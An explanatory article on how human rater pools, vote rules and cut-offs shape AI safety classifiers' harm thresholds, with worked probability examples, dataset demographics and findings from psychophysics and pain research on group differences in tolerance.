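# How rater pools set AI harm thresholds, and whose tolerance they represent

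## How human ratings become a harm threshold

A harm threshold is the point on a severity or probability scale above which an AI system treats something as unacceptable. Above it, a chatbot refuses to answer, an image generator returns nothing, or a website holds a comment for a moderator. Companies cannot decide every case by hand, so developers ask people to judge a sample and train software to imitate their answers. These people are called raters, and each comment, prompt, chatbot reply or image they judge is called an item. A dataset's rater pool is everyone whose ratings go into it.

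Raters differ in tolerance, meaning how severe an item must seem to them before they call it unacceptable. A harm threshold based on ratings therefore builds the raters' tolerance into a product that other people use. The rater pool is rarely a sample of the target population, the people whose judgement the threshold should represent.

Raters matter most for harms that depend partly on how people perceive the content, such as offence, hate, sexual and violent content, bias, and risky medical or financial advice. For dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the limit depends mainly on expert estimates of how much damage the model's help could add, and a developer would learn little about that from a survey of public tolerance. Datasets can still include both kinds of harm. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), which describes a benchmark for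 safety filters, lists weapons and cyberattacks alongside hate speech, and one team of raters labels all of it. However, those raters only sort conversations into categories, which is much easier than estimating casualties.

### Gathering and rating the items

The best-documented pipeline belongs to Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 to score comments for "toxicity" and will shut down at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and identifies 241 papers that use or study it.

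Before anyone can rate items, somebody has to gather them. Jigsaw's included comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For newer systems, items often come from a red team, a group that a developer pays or invites to provoke harmful output. Its members mostly look for the harms that occur to them. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety*, drew on such a source for DIVE, a dataset about AI-generated images. They started with over 6,000 prompt-image pairs that participants in a public challenge had submitted as unsafe, and kept 1,000, favouring those on which earlier ratings were most evenly split. DIVE is therefore useful for studying disagreement, but a poor guide to how often people disagree about ordinary images.

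Software sometimes selects the texts that human raters judge. *TWGuard* (2026) describes a safety filter for a local language setting whose developers scored candidate texts with Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation tool, then used the scores to pick which ones raters would see. Any tolerance those two tools had absorbed therefore affected the selection before the new raters began.

Raters then answer a yes/no question or use an ordinal scale (one with ordered steps, such as "not harmful" to "completely harmful"). *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reports that for Perspective, at least ten crowd workers rated each comment on four steps from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation. The workers first had to pass a test on examples with "correct" answers, so whoever wrote the answer key decided, by their own tolerance, who could join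 the pool.

The wording of the question also affects the ratings. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to raters joined the two conditions with "or", so rudeness alone was enough. DIVE's raters answered both how harmful they found each image themselves and how harmful others would find it, and they gave lower scores on the first question. A developer who asked only the first question would end up with a laxer threshold than one who asked only the second, even with the same raters and images.

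Raters also differ in how they use the scale. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) model a rating in two stages. A rater forms an impression of how severe an item is, then turns that impression into a number. Two raters with the same impression can give different numbers because one favors the ends of the scale and the other stays near the middle. Mishra and colleagues warn that these habits can pass into training data and lead models to refuse harmless requests.

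Pools can also be very small. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of how to train safety classifiers, had six university students aged about 20 to 25 label the prompts that were hardest for an automatic filter to classify, those with a mean probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The researchers divided this range into six equal parts and gave each student one part, about 320 prompts on average. The students first calibrated together on 30 shared prompts, but each part still depended on one person's tolerance, which matters most for borderline prompts like these. If one student had been lenient, fewer prompts in that part would have been labelled harmful, and nobody could have told whether the student or the prompts were the cause.

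Developers still influence the threshold when the rater pool is larger and more varied. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* relied on a core of 20 to 30 professional raters from several regions, but the researchers reviewed the first 200 conversations themselves and sent back any work with a high error rate. At that stage, an "error" almost certainly meant a rating that differed from the researchers' own reading.

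### Five raters, one item

Several ratings of an item have to be combined into one label. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, describe majority vote as the typical method. They object that it lumps together three sources of disagreement that call for different remedies: raters who misread the task, instructions that leave room for interpretation, and people who hold different values. Averaging the scores is also common, usually across only a few raters. Rastogi and colleagues report that real safety evaluations normally collect three to five ratings per item.

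With so few, the make-up of the pool matters a great deal. Suppose a member of group A flags a certain joke as harmful with probability 0.3, and a member of group B with probability 0.7. Five raters judge it independently and the majority decides. If all five come from group A, the joke gets the label "harmful" when three, four or five of them flag it:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

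If a B replaces one of the As, a majority flags the joke when either the B and at least two of the four remaining As flag it, or the B doesn't but at least three As do. The probability of this is 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.08, or about 0.27. The same method works for the other mixtures.

| Raters from A | Raters from B | Probability that the majority says "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.27 |
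| 3 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.84 |

The joke is the same in every row; only the pool has changed. Nor do extra raters help if they are more of the same: with 25 raters, all from group A, the probability falls to about 0.02. The label gets more repeatable and no more representative. (The rule matters as well. If a single flag were enough, five As would label the joke harmful with probability 0.83.)

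Rastogi and colleagues ran a version of this on real ratings. They drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from all other raters, compared the two average scores with a cut-off, and repeated the draw 100 times. They did this with South Asian, Latinx and Black raters in turn as the group. Each time, they found 24 to 28 images in the "bias" category that the group would probably flag and the other raters would probably pass. That is roughly one in seventeen of the category's 450 images, in a set that the researchers had picked for disagreement. Most labels stay the same when the pool changes, and the ones that change are near the cut-off.

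### From labels to a cut-off

Developers use the labels to train a classifier, which scores new items, or a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training so that the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a safety classifier that also serves as a training signal for other models. Language models voted on most of the classifier's labels, with a small set of human labels as the reference, so a few people's judgement influenced how more than a million examples were labelled.

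The proportion of safe examples in the training data affects a classifier's harm threshold. Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples made the classifier more permissive about borderline items. Its later recipe, however, uses extra safe examples to train the stricter of two models. One of these descriptions appears to be a mistake, but in both, the proportion of safe examples changes the threshold.

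Finally, someone sets the threshold, the score at which the system acts. An ideal classifier trained on labels like those in the table would give the joke a score of 0.16 if five A raters labeled each item, and 0.84 if five B raters did. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore allow the joke with the A raters' labels and block it with the B raters'. With two A raters and three B raters per item, the score would be 0.58, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the joke but one of 0.8 would allow it.

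Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, an older documentation page for its commenting platform, gives a default threshold of 0.8. Commenters whose comments get a higher Perspective score see a warning and have a chance to rewrite. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses a default of 0.5 for each of seven harm categories, which users can change without retraining. Google lets developers who build on its Gemini models set a blocking level for each harm category, and its *Safety settings* page gives the default for models including Gemini 2.5 as "Off". Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers using Perspective mostly chose their own cut-off for each study and didn't document the decision.

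The meaning of a cut-off also depends on what the score measures. Perspective's score estimates how likely a reader is to perceive a comment as toxic, which Rieder and Skop distinguish from how severe the comment is. A remark that nearly everybody finds slightly rude can outscore a threat that only its targets recognise. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* page lists options to block on probability alone or on probability and severity together. Hartmann and colleagues doubt that Perspective's score works even as a probability. Jigsaw normalised it against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, unlike real comment sections, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that eight in ten readers would object.

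### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a safe item that the system flags, and a false negative is an unsafe item that it misses. Lowering a given classifier's cut-off produces fewer false negatives but more false positives. How much each error matters depends on the use. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) mentions that advertisers lose good placements when an overcautious filter excludes harmless pages. A crisis service would worry far more about what the filter misses.

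The terms "false positive" and "false negative" presuppose a correct answer, which is itself a label from some pool. Letting the joke through is a false negative if group B is the target population, and blocking it is a false positive if group A is. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces another safety classifier, examines that classifier's false positives, judges a notable portion of the reference labels debatable, and concludes that the true error rate is lower than the benchmarks indicate. That may be true, but developers who judge their own classifier's mistakes have an interest in the result.

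Qwen Team's results give cleaner evidence because they compare two settings of the same model. The classifier has a middle label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. Performance is measured by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsafe items caught. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from chatbot users, the mid-sized model scored 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another benchmark, it scored 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. The two benchmarks evidently have different thresholds for harm, and no single setting suits both. Qwen Team's headline average of 89.3 uses the better mode for each benchmark, which is possible only for someone who already knows whose threshold applies.

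### Personal views and written rules

So far, "rater" has meant both people who report their own views and policy raters, who apply written rules and try to set their own views aside. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive, and argue that a dataset should aim for one or the other. A dataset that does neither can't serve as a survey of beliefs and doesn't consistently encode any one belief.

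One experiment randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20 to label 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third.

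Detailed rules can make people label alike. The third group, which received only a brief definition, was about as divided as the group that received none. Perspective's instructions, with one sentence of definition and eight examples, are probably closer to that brief definition than to the detailed guidelines. If so, its labels depend a good deal on the crowd workers' own tolerance, even though the workers appear to share a standard.

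The raters reached 0.78 agreement because they were applying the same document, so the figure doesn't show that the rules are right or that the public would accept them. Written rules move the choice of tolerance from the raters to whoever wrote the rules. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in this, because people can challenge a published rule in a way they can't challenge a crowd's unspoken leanings. They also concede that no guideline covers every case, and that raters fall back on personal judgement in the gaps. A ban on "offensive language", to take an example from Oesterling and colleagues, leaves open whether a teacher may quote a slur to explain it, and deciding this requires another choice about values.

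Collecting personal views avoids that problem but requires many raters. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs about a single item takes dozens if not hundreds of raters from the population in question. One toxicity study they cite had 641 raters, but for only 15 items.

Recent tools make the rule-writer's role explicit. With the models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer writes a safety policy in ordinary language and the classifier applies it, so a new policy needs no new round of ratings. For developers who would rather not write their own, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplies ready-made policies for young users. Testing still relies on labels. In the internal tests that OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes, the model gets credit for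 an item only if its classifications under every policy at once match a "golden set" of labels, which somebody had to decide.

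## Name the target population and check the rater pool against it

Whether a rater pool is representative depends on whom it is meant to represent. A developer might want its harm threshold to reflect the tolerance of the product's users, a country's residents, everyone the product affects, or the groups that an item targets. These populations overlap, but they can judge the same item differently.

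### One post, four populations

One social media post in CREHate, a hate speech dataset, wishes Uganda well in "Fighting back against violent homosexuality & the grooming". In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) grouped the post's raters by the values common in their countries. They used the Inglehart–Welzel map, which draws on the World Values Survey to score countries from traditional to secular and from "survival" (security comes first) to "self-expression". Eleven of the 15 raters from secular, self-expression countries found the post harmful, compared with one of the five from secular, survival countries.

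Suppose the target population is a service's users, and that they all come from these two groups of countries. Counted equally, 12 of the 20 raters object, so a majority vote blocks the post. But the pool has three times as many raters from the first group as from the second. If the users were split evenly, the best estimate would be the average of 73% and 20%, or about 47%, and the post would stay up. The verdict flips once the first group makes up less than about 56% of users. (With only five raters in the second group, the 20% is itself very rough.)

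If the target population is the residents of Uganda, none of the 20 ratings helps measure their tolerance, because CREHate's raters were nationals of Australia, Britain, the US, Singapore and South Africa.

The post targets gay people, above all gay Ugandans. CREHate recorded its raters' sexual orientation, so one could look up how any gay raters among the 20 voted. The target population changes with every item, though, so a post about Catholics would need different raters.

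"Everyone affected" is the broadest target population, since it includes people who never use the service but might suffer from what its users read there. No census lists them, so a developer has to approximate, perhaps with the adult population of the relevant countries plus extra raters from the groups that harmful content targets. How much extra weight to give those raters is a separate question. Users are the easiest population to count, but people the product has already driven away don't appear in its logs.

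A representative sample can still produce a threshold that is hard to defend. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) had five language models answer questions from the World Values Survey, and used three of the same models to judge whether the answers violated human rights charters. Models whose answers were less like those of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries were 2% to 4% more likely to give an answer that violated a charter. Some agreed that "a husband should always know where his wife is". Five models, all now old, are too few to separate the effect of culture from that of their other differences. The problem exists whatever the experiment shows, because if most residents of a country approve of the Uganda post, a representative pool will too. A developer who finds this unacceptable needs a rule that doesn't depend on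 the sample.

### Psychology's narrow samples

The term WEIRD comes from a dispute in psychology about how far results from a narrow sample generalise. *The neglected 95%* (Arnett, 2008) examined six leading American psychology journals and found that 68% of subjects in articles from 2003 to 2007 came from the US and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. *The neglected 95% revisited* (Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett, 2021) put the American share a decade later at a little over 60%. Samples from other English-speaking countries and Western Europe made up most of the difference, while those from the countries where most people live were still only 4–5% of the total. Computing research also focuses mostly on Western populations. Reviews cited by Zhou and colleagues found this focus in 73% of papers at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction,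 and 84% at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing.

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, argued that this matters because WEIRD subjects are often outliers. They reviewed experiments that compared populations on tasks ranging from visual illusions to fairness and moral reasoning, and found substantial differences in many of them. They accepted that people everywhere probably share a great deal, but argued that nobody can tell from WEIRD subjects alone which findings are universal. They considered it reasonable to generalise from a narrow sample only when there is good evidence that populations vary little on the matter, or when the sample sits near the middle of the human range.

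Harm ratings don't obviously meet either condition. Henrich and colleagues left personal values out of their review because researchers already expect them to vary, and people draw on personal values when they judge whether a joke is harmful. A developer with a narrow pool therefore needs evidence that people outside it would rate the items similarly. But raters who share values can still give different ratings because they interpret the question differently. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that differences in interpretation partly explain why results vary in economic games.

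How different are countries from one another? Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, adapted a measure of genetic distance to answers in the World Values Survey. Pick two people at random and note whether they answer a question differently. Let H_T be the probability that they do when both come from the combined population of two countries, and H_g the average probability when both come from the same country. The distance between the countries on that question is

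(H_T − H_g) / H_T

The distance is 0 if the two countries answer alike, and 1 if everyone in one country says yes and everyone in the other says no. For the joke that 30% of group A and 70% of group B would flag, H_T is 0.50 and H_g is 0.42, so the distance is 0.16. Across the whole survey, the distance between the US and China is 0.150.

The distance from the US is 0.026 to Canada, 0.080 to Germany, 0.093 to India, 0.144 to the Philippines and 0.234 to Egypt. On this measure, adding Indian raters broadens an American pool less than adding Egyptian raters would. Two countries can be about equally far from the US and still differ from each other, as Japan (0.115) and Norway (0.124) do. Regions within India are 0.11 apart on average, farther than India as a whole is from the US, so a few dozen raters from one Indian city represent the country poorly.

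Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, trained software to guess people's countries from their survey answers, and got similar distances from the US and China. But all these figures concern general beliefs and behaviour, so they are a weak basis for predicting how a country's raters will judge harm. A large distance is still a good reason to recruit raters there.

### Many Labs 2 and its critics

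The main evidence on the other side comes from *Many Labs 2* (2018), in which Klein and colleagues repeated 28 psychology studies with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories, running each study in about half of 125 samples. Fifteen of the original findings replicated. Effect sizes varied significantly between samples for 11 of the 28 studies, but the variation was mostly slight, and only one effect varied by what the researchers call a moderate amount. Results differed little between WEIRD and less WEIRD countries, and depended more on the effect being studied than on the location.

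Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, reply that the project was unlikely to find cultural differences. Their group includes Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, who have a stake in the answer. They note that 39% of participants were in the US, and that the average participant's country was culturally closer to the US than Germany is. They also simulated an effect of typical size that exists in the US and vanishes in the most culturally distant countries. The project's comparison of WEIRD and less WEIRD countries would have detected this difference only 28% of the time. Reanalysing the real data with a finer measure of culture hardly changed the conclusions, but the same data can't show much either way, so the question remains fairly open.

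A more basic difficulty is that *Many Labs 2* compared the size of effects, such as the gap between two experimental conditions, while a harm threshold depends on the level of the ratings. Suppose raters in two countries score an insult from 0 to 4, once with a slur in it and once without. In the first country the average is 3 with the slur and 2 without it, and in the second the averages are 2 and 1. The slur adds one point in both countries. But with a cut-off of 2.5, the first country's raters would block the version with the slur, and the second country's would allow both versions.

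If the project's results extend to harm ratings, a narrow pool might be good enough for learning what makes one item worse than another, but it would still be a bad basis for setting the cut-off.

### Who rated the datasets

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) reports the make-up of several older rater pools. About two-thirds of the crowd workers who rated a 2017 dataset of Wikipedia comments for toxicity were men, and about two-thirds had been to college. Nobody recorded their race. The POPQUORN pool was much closer to gender balance, with 124 men among the 262 people who rated its comments for offensiveness. Its researchers used quotas to approximate the US population, so the pool represents at most that one country.

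A rater pool can be mixed on one attribute and nearly uniform on another. NLPositionality, another toxicity dataset, drew on volunteers. Only about a third were men, and nearly three-quarters of those who gave their race were not white. But Saakyan and colleagues worked with 505 of its raters and found that 97% belonged to a single cultural zone, meaning a cluster of countries with similar values and history.

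Saakyan and colleagues write that the feedback data developers use to train chatbots typically comes from a geographically homogeneous pool of raters. Their examples are three datasets from 2022, two by Anthropic and one by DeepMind.

More recent pools can be narrower still. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 16 raters to build three benchmarks for toxicity detectors. All 16 were men from the same country who worked or studied at universities and had training in machine learning, although the researchers had welcomed people "from diverse backgrounds and disciplines" in the recruitment form. Six raters picked the most prominent category for each training item. Ten marked every category that applied to the validation and test items, and a majority vote decided the labels.

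To their credit, Kou and colleagues publish the make-up of their rater pool and concede that it lacks variety, but they argue that the task is "objective and category-driven", which keeps gender and regional bias low. This is plausible for some of their 15 categories, such as malware, but much less so for "hateful or violent content" or "adult content", which are defined in a few words and leave raters to decide how much is too much. Raters also decided which items were harmless, because one category is "none of the above". Majority voting filters out one rater's quirks but not a bias that all ten share. The argument might still be right, but a pool with no women or foreigners can't test it.

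Few researchers publish that much about their raters. Saakyan and colleagues searched major computing conferences and followed citations from prominent safety datasets, which gave them 1,062 candidate records. Only eight datasets, a very small number for the whole field, came with both demographic data on the raters, such as age and gender, and geo-cultural data, such as country of birth. The search used broad terms like "culture" and "safety", so many of the records were probably never suitable, and eight in 1,062 doesn't measure the share of safety datasets that report properly.

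| Dataset | What the raters judged | Raters | Average raters per item | Where the raters were from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | 32 | Residents of Britain and the US |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | 3 | Ten or more countries |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1,300 | 1 | Ten or more countries |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 52 | Residents of the US and India |
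| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 18 | Ten or more countries |
| D3 | Offensive text | 4,300 | 30 | Ten or more countries |
| CREHate | Toxic posts | 1,000 | 26 | Nationals of five countries |
| Severity | How severe harmful topics are | 1,400 | 742 | Residents of eight countries |

In PRISM, each person rated only their own conversations, so if Brazilians gave harsher ratings than Britons, the difference could come from the raters or the conversations. CulturalFrames has a similar problem because raters from each culture saw a different set of images. D3, CREHate, DICES-990 and Severity avoid this by having raters from several countries judge the same items.

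None of the eight stratified its raters by both cultural background and demographics, meaning that none recruited a set number of raters from each subgroup, such as women aged 18 to 27 in one country. D3 came closest. Its researchers balanced gender and age within each cultural zone but didn't record ethnicity.

### Auditing a pool

An audit starts with a written description of the target population that is specific enough for its members to be counted, such as "adults who used the service last month, by country". The developer then needs data on the same attributes, in the same categories, for both the raters and that population. If the raters' form offers only "Asian" and the census separates South Asians from East Asians, nobody can compare each group's share of the raters with its share of the population.

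Age, gender, ethnicity and education are the usual starting point, but country is harder to assign. Where researchers haven't asked raters about their culture or values directly, Saakyan and colleagues recommend using the country where a rater has lived longest or was born. Current residence can mislead because the rater may have just moved, and nationality can mislead because people with two passports may report the one that earns more on crowd-work platforms. In *Many Labs 2*, about 16% of participants were born outside the country where they took part, and at some sites in the United Arab Emirates the share was as high as 61%. DIVE's South Asian raters all lived in Britain or the US, so their ratings are poor evidence about people in South Asia.

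The developer should also record how each rater joined. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that *Many Labs 2* recruited through universities and an online work platform, which tend to reach educated, digitally literate people in any country.

These attributes are only proxies. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier findings that raters' moral values and individual habits predict their ratings better than demographics do, though data on values and habits are costly to collect. Brown and colleagues found that raters' gender, race and education had little bearing on whether a language model agreed with them, while how much the raters disagreed with one another mattered far more. That result concerns agreement between models and raters, so it doesn't show that groups share a threshold. But it does suggest that a pool can match the population on these attributes and still miss much of the disagreement.

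The developer then works out each stratum's share of the population and of the pool. The strata should combine attributes, because separate totals can hide a gap. Suppose a service has users in two countries, X and Y, and a pool of 100 raters:

| Stratum | Share of target population | Share of pool | Pool share ÷ population share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country X, under 40 | 20% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Country X, 40 and over | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
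| Country Y, under 40 | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Country Y, 40 and over | 10% | 0% | 0 |

The rater pool contains nobody aged 40 or over from country Y. A report that listed country and age separately would not show this gap, because half the raters come from each country and 60% are under 40, and both figures match the population exactly.

Some verdicts are clear even when one stratum has no raters. If 20% of raters in each of the other three strata flag an item, those strata contribute 18 percentage points to the population's total. The empty stratum could add 0 to 10 points, so the total is between 18% and 28%, and most of the population would pass the item whatever the missing people think. Sampling error would widen this range. If 40% of the first stratum and half of the second and third flag an item, the total is between 43% and 53%, so the data don't show whether a majority would flag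 it.

The ratings contain no information about the missing stratum, so the developer can't conclude that its members agree with younger people in country Y or with older people in country X. Weighting doesn't help because there are no ratings from the stratum to weight.

A stratum with one or two raters is barely better than one with none. When Saakyan and colleagues estimate whether most of a group would call an item harmful, they start by treating every possible rate of objection as equally likely. With no votes, the probability that a majority objects therefore stays at 50%. With three votes, none of them "harmful", it drops to about 6%. They leave out any group with fewer than three votes on an item, and any group whose raters are all of one gender or one age group. They applied the same test to ethnicity in only two of the six datasets in this analysis. A developer who wants to set a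 threshold for a group will need far more than three votes.

Saakyan and colleagues warn that raters become easier to identify as researchers collect more data about them. Two genders, three age bands, five ethnicities, three levels of education and two countries make 180 combinations, more than the 119 raters in DICES-990. Many raters in a pool of that size would be the only person with their combination. Knowing raters' sexual orientation would help a developer judge the Uganda post, but gay sex is a crime in Uganda, and a leak could put raters there in danger.

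A developer can reduce the risk by making sensitive questions optional, storing the answers apart from the ratings, and publishing only the table of shares, with very small strata merged. Merging can hide an empty stratum, so the published table should mark which strata had no raters before merging. Outsiders could then see which groups were missing, but they couldn't check how the groups' ratings differed without the individual records.

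## What psychophysics says about thresholds and how they vary between groups

Developers can't tell from the makeup of a rater pool whether its groups differ in tolerance. A rater who flags many items may be intolerant, or may be bad at telling harmful items from harmless ones. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates the strength of a stimulus to what people report about it, can separate these explanations. Researchers in the field also have decades of data on how thresholds differ between groups, though mostly for pain and vision.

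### The psychometric function

Suppose a researcher plays a tone many times at different volumes and asks a listener each time whether they heard it. The listener almost never says yes to the quietest tones and almost always says yes to the loudest. In between, the share of yeses rises along an S-shaped curve, the psychometric function. A common formula for it is

P(yes) = Φ((x − μ) / σ)

Here x is the strength of the stimulus, and Φ(k) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point k standard deviations above its mean. The listener says yes half the time when x equals μ, and psychologists usually take this point as the threshold. A smaller σ makes the curve steeper. Even one person's threshold is not a sharp line, because near μ the same person sometimes says yes and sometimes no.

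When a rater judges whether an insult is unacceptable, μ is the rater's tolerance. Suppose two raters, both with σ = 1, have tolerances of 5.0 and 5.5 on a severity scale. The first calls an insult of severity 5 unacceptable 50% of the time, and the second does so 31% of the time. For an insult of severity 8, the figures are 99.9% and 99.4%. A modest gap in tolerance therefore changes many verdicts on borderline items but hardly any on extreme ones.

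The curve doesn't show why a person's μ is high. A listener who says yes only to loud tones may have poor hearing, or may hear well but be reluctant to say yes when unsure.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s, gets around this by including trials without a tone. Saying yes when there is a tone is a hit, and saying yes when there isn't one is a false alarm. In harm ratings, flagging an item is a hit if an answer key labels it harmful and a false alarm if the key labels it harmless.

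The theory assumes that every item gives the rater an impression of how harmful it is. Impressions of harmless items follow a normal distribution, and so do impressions of harmful items, with the same spread but a higher mean. The rater says "harmful" whenever the impression exceeds a fixed point. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the fixed point lies above or below the midpoint between them:

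d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z is the reverse of Φ and turns a proportion back into standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Here are three imaginary raters who judge the same items:

| Rater | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.84 | 0.16 | about 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.93 | 0.31 | about 2 | about −0.5 |
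| Caro | 0.69 | 0.31 | about 1 | 0 |

For Ben, z(0.93) is 1.48 and z(0.31) is −0.50, so d′ is 1.48 + 0.50 = 1.98 and c is −½(1.48 − 0.50) = −0.49. He tells harmful items from harmless ones as well as Ana does, but he needs less evidence before he objects. Caro, like Ana, favors neither answer, but is worse at telling the two kinds of item apart. A developer who counted only the harmless items that each rater flagged would see no difference between Ben and Caro. Training might improve Caro's ability to distinguish them, but whether Ben's criterion suits the product depends on how bad each kind of error is.

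*Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media* (Sheth, Shalin and Kursuncu, 2021) frames toxicity labelling in this way, argues that culture affects the criterion, and warns that a low criterion produces many false alarms when toxic content is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments are harmful. Ana would catch 84 of them and flag 1,584 harmless comments. Ben would catch 93 and flag 3,069 harmless comments, so his nine extra catches come with almost 1,500 more false alarms.

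### Pain: the first report and the limit

Pain researchers measure both pain threshold and pain tolerance. In *A systematic literature review of 10 years of research on sex/gender*, Racine, Tousignant-Laflamme and colleagues (2012) define the pain threshold as the least pain a person can identify. Pain tolerance is the most pain the person is ready to bear. In the cold-pressor test, people put a hand in icy water. They reach their threshold when they first report pain and their tolerance when they pull the hand out. A harm threshold has more in common with pain tolerance than with the pain threshold, since it marks what people will put up with.

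Groups can differ substantially in pain tolerance but very little in pain threshold. *Racial and ethnic differences in experimental pain sensitivity* (2017) reviews 41 studies and pools those that compared African Americans with non-Hispanic white Americans. It expresses each gap as a standardised mean difference, the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. African Americans' tolerance was lower by 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.10) and their ratings of pain were higher by 0.50. Their pain thresholds were lower by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

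A gap of 0.90 is large, but the two groups still overlap a lot. If tolerance is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a random African American would outlast a random white American about one time in four. The gaps varied with the size of the study, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Researchers disagree about what causes group differences in pain. In *Neural and sociocultural mediators of ethnic differences in pain* (2020), Losin, Woo and colleagues applied heat to 88 people in a brain scanner. African American participants rated the heat as more painful than Hispanic and white participants did, but they did not show a stronger response in a pattern of brain activity that closely tracks pain from physical stimuli. The groups differed instead in brain regions involved in valuing things and regulating emotion. African American participants also reported more discrimination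 and less trust in the experimenter, a white man who tested everyone.

Losin and colleagues conclude that the extra pain comes largely from social context. They have fairly good evidence that the groups process the physical stimulus similarly, but weaker evidence that discrimination causes the extra pain. They tested 19 social and cultural measures, and only one statistically accounted for part of the gap in average ratings (p = 0.03). That measure was how often people had responded to discrimination, for example by filing a complaint.

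In *Racial/ethnic differences in experimental pain sensitivity and associated factors*, Kim, Greenspan and colleagues (2019) studied a far larger sample of 3,159 healthy American adults. Part of the difference in heat tolerance between racial and ethnic groups was associated with catastrophizing, a tendency to dwell on pain, magnify it and feel helpless. But they measured everything at about the same time, so the data can't show whether the catastrophizing or the difference in tolerance came first.

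People can be wrong about how pain differs between groups. *Beliefs about race differences in pain vs. actual race differences in pain* (Mehok, Meints and colleagues, 2023) found that participants thought white people were more sensitive to pain than Black people, but the white participants tolerated the cold-pressor test better. Beliefs about raters could be wrong too, so a developer shouldn't guess which group is more tolerant.

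### The dispute over sex differences

Researchers dispute even the size of the difference in pain sensitivity between men and women. *Sex differences in the perception of noxious experimental stimuli* (Riley et al., 1998) pooled earlier experiments and found that women were more sensitive, with effect sizes of 0.55 for pain threshold and 0.57 for tolerance. The paper calculated that a study needs 41 people of each sex for a 70% chance of detecting differences of this size. Only seven of the 34 studies in an earlier review had groups that large.

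Racine and colleagues covered the next ten years of experiments and found no clear, consistent pattern of sex differences. With cold pain, women had significantly lower tolerance in 80% of the experiments that measured it, but a significantly lower threshold in only 23%. The review counted significant results instead of pooling the sizes of the differences, so a small experiment that missed a real difference counted as evidence of no difference. With pressure pain, for example, only 41% of the studies found a lower threshold in women, but all five studies with at least 41 people of each sex did.

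Later experiments mostly fit the view that differences between men and women are easier to find in pain tolerance than in pain threshold. In *Limitations in the Assessment of Pain Reporting Reliability*, men tolerated an average of 50.0°C and women 48.4°C, a standardised difference of 0.98. The standardised difference in threshold was 0.34 and not significant. People with higher thresholds also tended to have higher tolerance (correlation 0.65), but one measure can't substitute for the other.

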